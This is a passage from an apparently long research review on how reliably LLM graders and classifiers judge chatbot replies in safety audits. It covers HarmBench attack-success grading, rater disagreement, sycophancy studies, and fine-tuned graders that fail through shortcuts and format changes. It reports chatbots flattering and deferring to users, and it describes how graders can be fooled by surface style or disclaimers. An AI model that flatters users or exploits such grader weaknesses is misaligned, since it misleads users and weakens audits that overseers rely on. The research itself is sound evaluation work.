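| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99% | 57.1% | 3% |

An auditor would have reported an attack success rate of 53%, 36%, 8% or 3% on the same replies, depending on the grader. The larger Qwen model has the best precision in the table but misses five in six harmful replies. The smaller one is barely more accurate than a grader that never flags anything, which would be right on 55% of these replies. Youden's J is 0.81 for the HarmBench grader, 0.52 for Phi-3.5-mini, 0.16 for the larger Qwen model and 0.05 for the smaller. With either Qwen model as the grader, most of any true difference between two audited models would therefore be missing from their reported rates.

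The comparison favours the HarmBench grader in several ways. The 596 replies come from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate that grader. Mazeika and colleagues probably used the same set, give or take a few items, when they tuned their teacher's instructions to match human verdicts. The HarmBench grader also ran with its official prompts, whereas Gao did not tune the rubric for the prompted models and accepts that its wording may explain some of their misses. A developer who refined the rubric, or used a much larger model, might well close much of the gap. Still, Gao's results show that a small model with an untested rubric can miss almost everything.

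The trained grader's main weakness is over-flagging, which matters more when harmful replies are rare. With the error rates above, a model that complied with 5% of harmful requests would appear to comply with 20%, and three in four flags would be false. Specificity might be higher in such an audit, since a plain refusal is probably easier to recognise than the near misses that attacks tend to produce. Gao proposes multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. On the 596 replies, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. Applying the precision measured on those replies to the 5% example gives 17%, which is too high because precision is much lower when harmful replies are that rare.

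### When raters disagree with each other

The annotators in both of those tests had a fairly concrete question to answer. Many audit criteria depend more on the reader's judgement, so some of a grader's apparent errors come from the human labels. An auditor can only separate these from the grader's own errors if several people label the same items. Akpinar and colleagues used one annotator to test the Microsoft graders, so it is impossible to tell how much of the graders' shortfall came from that person's labels.

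In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how people work with chatbots. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, label 3,171 user messages as collaborative or directive. A collaborative message builds on the chatbot's last reply, for instance by praising one idea and asking for more like it, while a directive one simply tells the chatbot to do something. Three annotators then applied the same definitions to 100 of the messages. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.51, but Haiku agreed with their majority at only 0.27, ranging from 0.20 on messages about generating an image to 0.40 on messages about a job application. Haiku had given each label to half of the sample, so chance agreement was 50%, and a kappa of 0.27 means that Haiku matched the majority on about 63% of messages.

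Disagreement among the human annotators explains only part of this. Haiku's kappa with individual annotators was between 0.25 and 0.30, about half the kappa between annotators, so the classifier labeled these messages less reliably than a fourth person would have.

These errors could have created differences between groups of users, although Morabito and colleagues argue that they could not, because Haiku was not told which group a message came from. Participants who believed they were using a stronger model wrote shorter messages on one task, and a classifier that handles short messages badly will make more errors on that group even without group labels.

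The study also used GPT-5 to score what the participants produced, and here it reports that the grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The average correlation was 0.30 in both cases. But the human figure compares one rater with another, while GPT-5's compares it with the average of three raters, which is a steadier target because individual quirks partly cancel. If pairs of raters correlate at *r*, another rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of three at roughly

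*r* × √3 / √(1 + 2*r*).

That gives 0.50 for the images, 0.39 for the job-application messages and 0.32 for a task of inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored 0.58, 0.17 and 0.16 on the same tasks. It did at least as well as a person on the images, where there was a target image to compare against, and about half as well on the two tasks that depended on taste. The alternative annotator test, a formal procedure for deciding whether a grader can replace a person, avoids the problem by comparing the grader and the person with the same remaining annotators.

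### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and support whatever they already think. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 10,019 conversations in which people consulted a chatbot before making a choice. Four research assistants rated a random sample of 160 of these conversations, and two assistants rated each one.

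| Measure | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chatbot raised a given argument (share of verdicts that match) | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Flattery, from 1 to 9 (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Agreement with the user, from 1 to 9 (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The model's advantage on the first two measures is larger than chance would easily explain. People did better on the third, but that difference could be noise.

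Conlon and Schwardmann explain the first row with a simple model. It assumes that each argument is either present in a conversation or not, that people are right 84% of the time and Claude 93% of the time, and that errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Claude and a person agree with probability 0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16, or about 79%. Human errors lower both figures, but a comparison between two people includes both people's errors.

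Under the same assumptions, a perfect grader would agree with a single person on only 84% of items, and with the majority of three people on about 93%. A developer who saw the 84% figure might look for faults in a grader that has none. But the calculation assumes that each item has a right answer. That is close to true when the question is whether a chatbot mentioned the high hourly wage for a task, but it may not be true when the question is how flattering the chatbot was. A model could also agree well with individual people because its ratings are near the middle of theirs.

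Two sets of ratings can correlate well even when their averages differ widely, because correlation doesn't depend on the averages. In ordinary conversations, the assistants rated the chatbot's agreement with the user at 5.8 on average, where 5 is neutral, and Claude rated it at 7.5. For flattery, the averages were 5.4 and 6.3. An auditor who counted every conversation rated above 6 as sycophantic could therefore get very different totals from the two sets of ratings.

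Claude's ratings also showed a smaller effect than the assistants' when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. The assistants' ratings of the chatbot's agreement with the user rose by 1.16 points, and Claude's rose by 0.68. Their flattery ratings rose by similar amounts, 0.69 and 0.63. Both sets of ratings moved in the right direction every time, which was enough to confirm that the instruction had worked, but Claude's may have understated the effect.

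### Flattery against a written definition

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on flattery. Its benchmark tests chatbots against a written code of conduct, with requirements such as not inventing a human life story and not directing unsolicited praise at users. In an initial check that pooled all the requirements, the main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%).

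A second check used 20 replies for each of nine requirements, and two annotators labelled every reply using the grader's own rubric. The next table shows some of the results as the share of comparisons in which the verdicts matched.

| Requirement | Between annotators | Claude Opus 4.6 with annotators | GPT-5.4 with annotators | Gemini 3.1 Pro with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
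| No deferring to users who are wrong | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| No expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| No imitating human speech habits | 75% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| No hooks to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| All nine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Twenty replies are too few to give a precise figure for any one criterion. Still, the annotators usually agreed with each other about flattery, and all three graders' agreement with them was at least 20 points lower. On emotional expression, Claude Opus agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other. A developer who saw only the pooled figures would have had no reason to treat the two criteria differently.

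In the sycophancy study, the assistants' flattery ratings correlated at just 0.22, while annotators in this study agreed on 18 of 20 replies. Both groups judged flattery, but the assistants rated a whole conversation from 1 to 9, while the annotators used a rubric to give a yes or no on a single reply. Low agreement between people therefore does not prove that a criterion is too subjective to rate reliably. A narrower question or a better definition may be enough to improve agreement.

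The three graders agreed with each other on flattery much more than they agreed with people. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across all the replies scored for flattery, among the highest for any requirement. Their kappas with annotators on the 20 replies were 0.44, 0.38 and 0.33. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that models from three companies apply a similar standard for excessive praise, and that it differs from people's. If so, most of the error would remain even if a developer took the majority verdict of all three.

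### What a student would learn from such labels

The studies of collaboration, sycophancy and social conduct used only prompted graders. A distilled grader trained on those graders' labels would start with the same disagreements with people, and how those disagreements then changed would depend on the kind of error.

Some of a teacher's errors are close to random. If it wrongly passes one flattering reply in five, with no pattern to which, the student is trained on four correct labels for every wrong one among similar replies. It tends to learn the more common label, so it can be more accurate than its teacher. Taking repeated votes on each reply helps for the same reason.

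A student model learns its teacher's consistent errors. If the teacher always labels gushing praise of a user's business plan as ordinary politeness, the student can't learn the difference from those labels, and more labels from the same teacher won't help. The flattery results look more like this kind of error, because unrelated graders made similar judgements. Before training a student on such a criterion, a developer would do well to label a few dozen replies by hand and check the teacher's mistakes for a pattern.

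A student that copied Haiku perfectly would agree with it on every message but would match the annotators' majority on only about 63%. But where the teacher is more reliable than individual raters, as Claude may have been at spotting arguments, testing the student against one or two raters could understate how good it is.

### What a majority label hides

How2Judge, the HarmBench grader and Haiku were all tested against the majority verdict of three people. With five annotators, a majority verdict gives the same label to a reply that all five flag and a reply that only three flag, so a grader that disagrees is penalized equally on both.

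Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this can lead developers to choose the wrong grader. They focus on items with more than one defensible answer, because the criterion is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. Raters normally have to choose a single answer even when they would accept two. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable, and call the selected answers a response set.

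Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is toxic. Thirty would accept only "yes", 30 would accept only "no", and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If those 40 have to choose and three-quarters of them pick "no", the total is 40 votes for "yes" and 60 for "no", so the label becomes "no". A grader that flags the reply is marked wrong, although 70 of the 100 people would have accepted its verdict. Another reply, for which 40 people accept only "yes" and 60 accept only "no", would get the same votes and the same label, but in that case most people do think the grader is wrong. Forced-choice data can't be used to distinguish the two cases, no matter how much is collected.

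Guerdan and colleagues express the problem as

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*).

Here *θ* is the share of people who would give each response set if they answered carefully, *E* describes how often lapses of attention change the set they report, and *F* describes how they choose one answer from that set. Developers usually see only *O*, the shares of the final answers. To estimate *θ* from *O*, they need information about *E* and *F*, which they could get by collecting response sets for some of the items.

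*F* causes the problem for validation. A grader may resolve ambiguous cases differently from people and be marked wrong on items where either answer is reasonable. Another may resolve them the way people do, which hides its errors on clear items. In an experiment with five commercial models grading toxicity in a collection of online comments, the usual validation method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow for several reasonable answers. The experiment covered one dataset and one criterion, and it compared prompted graders, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how a developer built the grader.

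Majority labels can also distort the rate that an audit reports. If 40% of people would call each of 10,000 replies manipulative, the majority label is "no" every time and the audit reports a rate of zero, even though a randomly chosen person would object to 4,000 of the replies on average. The right figure to report depends on what the audit is for. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off, the share of people who must object before a reply counts, as a policy decision. The usual majority vote implicitly sets it at one half.

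Comparing a grader's probabilities with the spread of human answers accounts for disagreement that a majority label hides. If three of five people flag a reply, a score of 0.6 matches their answers exactly, while a score of 0.95 overstates their agreement. But the squared error against the majority label is 0.16 for the score of 0.6 and only 0.0025 for the score of 0.95. A developer who selects graders by that error will favour ones that are overconfident on contested items.

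Data on how much human raters disagree has to come from human raters. A developer could ask the teacher for its verdict on a reply several times and train the student on the share of each verdict, but those shares measure how consistent the teacher is with itself. The teacher can give the same verdict every time on a reply that people disagree about.

Measuring how people split on a reply takes many raters. Five raters can produce only six possible shares, and if people are evenly split, the share among five raters will typically be off by about 22 points. Getting within 10 points on a single reply would take around 100 raters. Errors in individual shares partly cancel when an auditor averages over many replies, so a few raters per reply may be enough to compare overall rates, but not to tell what people think of a particular reply.

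### Audits against a fixed policy

An auditor who checks a model against a written policy may have good reason to want a single answer for each reply. If a company has promised that its chatbot will not claim to have feelings, each reply either breaks that promise or doesn't. The opinions of people who haven't read the promise, or have misunderstood it, are irrelevant to whether a reply breaks it.

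The How2Judge pilots give this view some support. Alpha more than doubled after Ai2 improved the annotators' training and selected those who understood it. Much of the early disagreement was therefore probably confusion about what counted as a critical failure, and a grader that reproduced that disagreement would have reproduced the confusion. EUDAIMONIA's annotators, who worked from a written rubric, agreed on 90% of the flattery cases, so human disagreement doesn't account for the graders' 65% to 70% there.

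But a written policy does not settle every case. The same annotators agreed only 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, on whether a chatbot was imitating human speech habits, even with the definition in front of them. Somebody with authority over the policy has to decide such cases, and the auditor should record the rulings so that later labels follow them. Alternatively, the auditor could add "maybe" as a third verdict for replies where both yes and no are reasonable, as Guerdan and colleagues describe for ambiguous tasks. An auditor could also set a cut-off in advance, such as counting a reply as a violation if at least one of three trained annotators finds one. Either rule gives every reply a definite result and preserves the information that people disagreed.

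Graders can also apply the same policy differently. Huang and colleagues revised EUDAIMONIA's rubrics until Claude Opus's verdicts matched their own judgments, then gave the same rubrics to the other two graders. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of replies for using hooks to prolong the conversation, while Claude Opus flagged 49.3% of the same replies. Across all requirements, GPT-5.4 gave every model a higher violation rate than Claude Opus did, by 2 to 13 points. The graders still ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two graders. A student trained on GPT-5.4's labels would probably rank the models much like one trained on Claude Opus's labels, but the two students could report very different violation rates even if each agreed closely with its own teacher.

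## Experiments that change the grading task

How2Judge and the HarmBench grader did well on the kind of material their developers had trained them to grade. An auditor may want to use a grader for a slightly different task, such as scoring single replies when it was trained to compare pairs, grading long conversations when it was trained on single answers, or applying a criterion with a new exception. Huang and colleagues, who trained DeBERTa on other graders' data, also tested how such changes affect four published graders.

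The four graders are JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J. Auto-J has 13 billion parameters and was trained on public collections of chatbot answers that people had compared. The large model is a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. GPT-4 is now outdated, and all four graders are built on Meta's LLaMA models from 2023, so an auditor can't use the results to estimate how far a current small grader falls short of a current large one. The results do show what happens to a fine-tuned grader when its task changes.

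### Four graders on each other's tests

JudgeLM and PandaLM learned to compare two answers, Prometheus learned to score one answer from 1 to 5, and Auto-J learned to do both. Huang and colleagues ran each grader on the others' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible, and then on MT-Bench, where the conversations have several turns. The Prometheus column gives correlations with the test's scores, and the other columns give the share of verdicts that match the labels.

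| Grader | JudgeLM test (pairs) | PandaLM test (pairs) | Auto-J test (pairs) | Prometheus test (single answers) | MT-Bench (several turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

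JudgeLM-7B scores within two points of GPT-4 on its own test but 18 points below GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The other three models, which were also trained only on single-turn answers, score 12 to 15 points below GPT-4 on MT-Bench.

The near-tie on JudgeLM's own test is weak evidence of which grader is better, because an earlier version of GPT-4 supplied the labels. GPT-4's 84.2% therefore mostly measures how well two versions of GPT-4 agree. On the Prometheus test, whose labels also come from GPT-4, the small grader correlates with the labels at 0.86 and the later GPT-4 at 0.74. A distilled grader can match one set of labels more closely than a newer version of its teacher does without being the better judge.

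The graders that compare pairs did reasonably well on each other's pairs, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Accuracy fell sharply when the form of the task changed. When asked to choose between two answers, Prometheus was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's items, which is worse than guessing among "first", "second" and "tie". When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores, it was right on 54.2%. The question format therefore accounted for about half of its shortfall against GPT-4. The test sets also differ in which models wrote the answers, a change that *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies separately.

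Much smaller changes in format can also matter. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of JudgeLM without reference answers, then supplied references when testing it. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1% despite the extra information, while a version trained with references reached 80.2%. Training on a mix of both kinds of example fixed the problem, giving 76.9% agreement without references and 80.4% with them.

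### Answers that only look better

Each item in the LLMBar benchmark pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that does not. In four of its five sets, the wrong answer looks better on the surface. For example, it may be longer or more fluent. On one of these sets, Neighbor, the four fine-tuned graders chose correctly on 16.5% to 23.1% of items, while GPT-4 scored 64.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, so something about the wrong answers consistently led the fine-tuned graders to choose them.

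They scored 17% to 47% on the other three adversarial sets, where GPT-4 scored 75% to 77%. On the set without misleading style, they scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%, so style explains only part of the gap.

All four graders had learned to judge general quality, and in ordinary data the more fluent answer is often better. A grader for harmful compliance could rely on other surface features, such as disclaimers or the typical opening of a refusal. If one audited model adds a disclaimer to everything and another never does, a grader that relies on disclaimers will make different errors on the two models and may rank them wrongly.

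### Rewriting the criterion

With a prompted grader, an auditor can change the criterion by editing the rubric. To test whether this works with fine-tuned graders, Huang and colleagues adapted the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to grade for invented facts in three kinds of text and for toxicity in messages from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They also adapted Auto-J's prompt to grade for safety. They then ran the same items with each grader's original, general prompt. A grader that follows its prompt should do better when the prompt states the right criterion.

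In eight of the nine comparisons, accuracy was 0.3 to 4.1 points lower with the adapted prompt. On toxicity, for example, Auto-J scored 87.4% with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% with a prompt that didn't mention it. The exception was the safety test, where Auto-J had to pick the safer of two answers. The adapted prompt raised its accuracy there from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J hadn't lost all ability to follow a new instruction. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that the verdicts stayed the same, since some may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

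An auditor using a fine-tuned grader for claims of emotion might decide halfway through the audit that lines spoken in a role-play should no longer count. If the auditor adds a sentence saying so to the prompt and the rate barely changes, the grader may still be applying the old criterion, so the result doesn't show that few of the flagged replies were role-play. The Microsoft linear graders have no prompt to edit. For both kinds of grader, the safe way to change the criterion is to relabel the affected replies and retrain the grader.

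An auditor can check whether a grader responds to its criterion by reversing the criterion and counting how many verdicts change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without fine-tuning, on answers to medical questions. Only 16.8% of its verdicts changed for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. They also kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should have in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

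Another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand, but some may not have been exact opposites. For example, an answer can fail both "explains the dose clearly" and "explains the dose in a misleading way". Still, imperfect wording is unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. Small prompted graders can evidently ignore a criterion too, so a fine-tuned grader's insensitivity to its prompt doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning is the cause.

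### Why different designs give the same verdicts

According to Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning on one grading task turns a general language model into a task-specific classifier. The model learns which inputs in the training data received which verdict and loses much of its ability to follow other instructions. They tested this by training three designs on the same data. The first was Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot with 7 billion parameters, which gave its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna with its output layer replaced by a simple classification layer. The third was DeBERTa, which is about 20 times smaller and cannot hold a conversation.

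| Test set | Vicuna, verdict as text | Vicuna, classification layer | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| PandaLM | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Auto-J | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus (correlation) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

If the larger graders had been using their general knowledge of language to weigh the answers, they should have clearly outperformed DeBERTa. They did so only on the Auto-J test, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this was because many of the test's texts exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

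The three designs also gave very similar verdicts. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98 but with GPT-4's at only 0.62 to 0.63. Some of this similarity is harmless, because models that each smooth out the random errors in their training labels will agree with each other more than with any single set of noisy labels. The similarity shows that the training data mattered far more than the design, but it doesn't show that the shared verdicts were wrong. A second grader trained on the same labels therefore gives an auditor almost no independent check on the first.

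Other changes to the prompt produced more mixed evidence. When told to explain their reasoning before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first, following the output format they had learned. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.7 and 5.6 points on the two tests. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, but it also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the PandaLM test by 11 points, so the weakness isn't limited to fine-tuned graders. Huang and colleagues still use fine-tuned graders in their own method, CascadedEval, which sends the verdicts the grader is least confident about to GPT-4.

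### A shortcut in failed agent runs

A classifier can score well by using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in graders that read the log of a failed AI agent and identify the step where it went wrong.

The data were 311 logs of an agent playing a text-based game. Each log has 30 steps, and each step records an action, what the agent observed and, usually, the agent's reasoning. The benchmark's developers created each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it commit an error, then letting the run continue. The correct label is therefore the step where they intervened. No teacher model supplied the labels, so the graders aren't strictly distilled, but they learn from labelled examples in the same way.

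The method accidentally reveals where the error is. After the error, the actions and observations continue, but the reasoning fields are empty. A grader could therefore find the error in 310 of the 311 logs by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading the text.

In one log, the agent has to find a book. At step 7, it reasons that drawer 3 is empty and that it should try drawer 4. At step 8, where the developers injected the error, it reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and heads for the sofa to put the book down. A grader should identify step 8 as the error by comparing the two steps and detecting that the agent never found the book. But it could also answer "step 8" by using the shortcut and finding that the reasoning stops there, and the benchmark would give it full marks either way.

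Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each, and tested them on logs from tasks that were not in the training data. To check for the shortcut, they had another model fill every empty reasoning field after the error with a plausible sentence about the task. In the example, steps 9 to 30 would then also contain reasoning, but the mistake would still be at step 8.

| Grader | Original logs | Reasoning continued |
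|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned graders lost 31 to 99 points, while the others lost at most nine. On the original logs, the smallest fine-tuned grader had beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have had good reason to use the fine-tuned grader.

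The graders did not strictly follow the rule "pick the last step with reasoning". After the change, that rule would select step 30, but few of their answers moved there, and the 1.5-billion-parameter graders most often named step 29. Another control confirms that the graders' answers depended on the text after the error. Adding one generic sentence to every later step lowered the four fine-tuned graders' scores by between 1 and 59 points. Adding it to every step before the error did not lower the scores of the two graders that Xu and Gao tested this way.

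The larger fine-tuned graders still did better than every untuned model after the change, so they had learned more than where the reasoning ends. They may have learned to spot the mistakes or to use another shortcut. A simple word-counting classifier that reads each step in isolation finds the injected error in all 311 original logs and in 91% of the altered ones. It can't compare one step with another, so the wording of the injected errors must set them apart from the other steps. The errors may state the mistake plainly, or the injection may have left traces in the prose.

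A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A linear classifier on a language model's internal activations found 77.8% of the injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, although its training data included both. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The kind of task may explain some of the classifier's gap, since every coding failure in the test was injected. On general agent tasks alone, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 8.5 and could be due to chance. Developers of distilled graders face a similar risk when they use specially written prompts to provoke bad behaviour, because the provoked replies may share features that spontaneous ones lack.

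### Evidence that small graders can transfer

Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM transfers to new material, although the grading task in their test was still to compare two answers. They used PandaLM's test, and by their count 49% of its items belong to types of task absent from JudgeLM's training data, such as summarising. The largest version of JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, matched the human labels on 75.2% of the test, compared with 66.5% for the early GPT-4.

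The ToxicChat result is more surprising, because JudgeLM had no training in detecting toxicity.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.7% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 52.2% | 73.2% |

JudgeLM's higher accuracy is misleading here, because the figures imply that only about 12.7% of the messages are toxic. Youden's J, which doesn't depend on that share, works out at 0.56 for JudgeLM and 0.63 for GPT-4, so JudgeLM's grading ability does transfer to this task, with some loss. GPT-4 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Zhu and colleagues gave both graders the same template and threshold. With a prompt adapted to toxicity, a later GPT-4 reached 94.5% in Huang and colleagues' tests.

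Newer small models can grade well without any fine-tuning, at least on some tasks. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested how well 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, was right on 89.6% of items. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, reached 88.2%, and Qwen3-4B reached 87.8%.

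These graders were given the correct answer and often needed only to check whether two numbers matched, while an auditor looking for manipulation has no answer key. Accuracy fell where the task required more judgement. The top models scored 92% to 97% on mathematics but 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When giving quick verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 95.9% on mathematics to 58.7% on general reasoning. Phi-4, the best at checking answers, came ninth at rating the quality of conversations on MT-Bench, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of much larger models.

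Laddha and colleagues also told the graders to be lenient and forgive errors. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by ten points, while Qwen3-14B's hardly changed. They regard Qwen3-14B's stability as a strength, which it is when the answer is objectively right or wrong. But an auditor who deliberately makes a criterion more lenient needs the verdicts to change, so a grader whose verdicts hardly change under such instructions could be the wrong choice.

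### Size or narrow training

Huang and colleagues tested graders that were both small and narrowly trained, so their results alone can't separate the two explanations. Comparing models of the same size helps. In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to compare answers on 57 criteria, using labels mostly from GPT-4o. They then tested it on 27 criteria it had not seen, in kinds of task it had not graded. The table shows how often each grader matched human verdicts on text.

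| Grader | Agreement with people on unseen criteria |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untuned | 49.1% |
| Themis-8B, fine-tuned on text criteria | 58.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, untuned | 77.3% |
| UFEval-7B, fine-tuned on 57 criteria | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% |

Broad training raised the small model's agreement by 29 points, to about the level of an untuned model ten times larger. A distilled grader can therefore learn to apply new criteria if its training covers enough others. But the new criteria were fairly close to the old ones, and Hong and colleagues themselves argue that qualities such as engagement and creativity are linked. The task was also still to choose between two answers. An auditor can't assume that the same training would prepare a grader to judge whether an answer encourages users to violate someone's privacy.

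Larger graders with narrow training can also do badly when the task changes. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared graders on a test of whether AI agents use software tools correctly, where guessing scores 25%. RM-R1, a fine-tuned grader that does well on other benchmarks, scored 19.9% with 14 billion parameters and 23.9% with 32 billion. Untuned Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%. Xu and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter grader, trained on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of grading task, scored 80.3%, ahead of GPT-5's 75.8%. Their training data included faulty tool calls, so the test was more familiar to their grader than to RM-R1. *FairJudge* (2026) likewise reports strong results for graders with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and attributes them to how its developers built the training data.

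Size matters more when the material is hard to judge. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers, Xu and colleagues' broad training raised their small grader only to 55.7%, compared with 52.3% for untuned Qwen3-8B. Two untuned OpenAI models from the same family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored 59.4% and 70.3%, and GPT-5 scored 84.9%. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests graders of AI research agents, also found that small open models did poorly in most settings and that larger ones did better but were still unreliable. Among the graders of failed agent runs, the 8-billion-parameter ones relied much less on the shortcut than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones trained on the same data.

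Narrow training therefore better explains why graders fail when the task format or criterion changes, while limited ability better explains their errors on hard material. Recognising that a reply claims emotions takes little expertise, so for a criterion like this a developer would probably gain more from varied training data than from a bigger model. The training set could include the same reply under several criteria, with labels that depend on the criterion, so that a grader has to use the criterion to get the verdict right.

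## Experiments that change the model being graded

A grader trained on varied data can still have to grade a model that writes unlike any in its training set. This happens often in audits, since a new model's release is a common reason to run one. The correct verdict on a given reply is the same whichever model wrote it, so in theory the problem is covariate shift. Researchers have tested it by training graders on older models' answers, by rewriting answers in another style, and by collecting the strange outputs that attacks on models produce.

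### Graders trained on weaker models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader's input as a combination of two distributions. The question distribution covers what users ask, including subject and difficulty, and the response distribution covers how models answer, including their style, ability and quirks. The experiment varies the two separately because a new audited model changes the responses, while a new set of prompts changes the questions.

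The main test uses DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models attempted each problem 20 times. Four older or smaller models, which the researchers call weak, were right on 17% to 26% of attempts, and five strong ones were right on 42% to 50%. The researchers then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and asked a grader to pick the correct one. Both answers came from the same model, so the grader could not choose by recognising the better model's style.

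Each grader trained on 70,000 pairs, either all from weak models or all from strong ones, and the two sets covered the same problems. The teacher, GPT-4o, wrote explanations and verdicts for each pair. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could separate GPT-4o's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Some graders learned to imitate the right verdicts, some learned to prefer a right verdict to a wrong one through direct preference optimisation (DPO), and some did both. Applying these three methods to three base models of 8 to 24 billion parameters produced nine graders for each training set.

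Graders often favour whichever answer comes first, so Singh and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and gave credit only if the grader was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. They then defined two measures:

FutureProof = accuracy on strong answers − accuracy on weak answers, for a grader trained on weak answers

RefreshAdvantage = accuracy of a grader trained on strong answers − accuracy of a grader trained on weak answers, both tested on strong answers

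The table shows accuracy on unseen problems for the graders trained with both methods and for the same models before training.

| Base model | Untrained: weak answers | Untrained: strong answers | Trained on weak: weak answers | Trained on weak: strong answers | Trained on strong: weak answers | Trained on strong: strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
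| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

For Mistral-24B, FutureProof is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 points and RefreshAdvantage is 71.1 − 65.2 = 5.9 points. FutureProof was negative for all nine graders trained on weak answers, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on strong answers helped in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text credits the largest gain to Mistral-24B, but its raw accuracies show that it belongs to Ministral-8B.)

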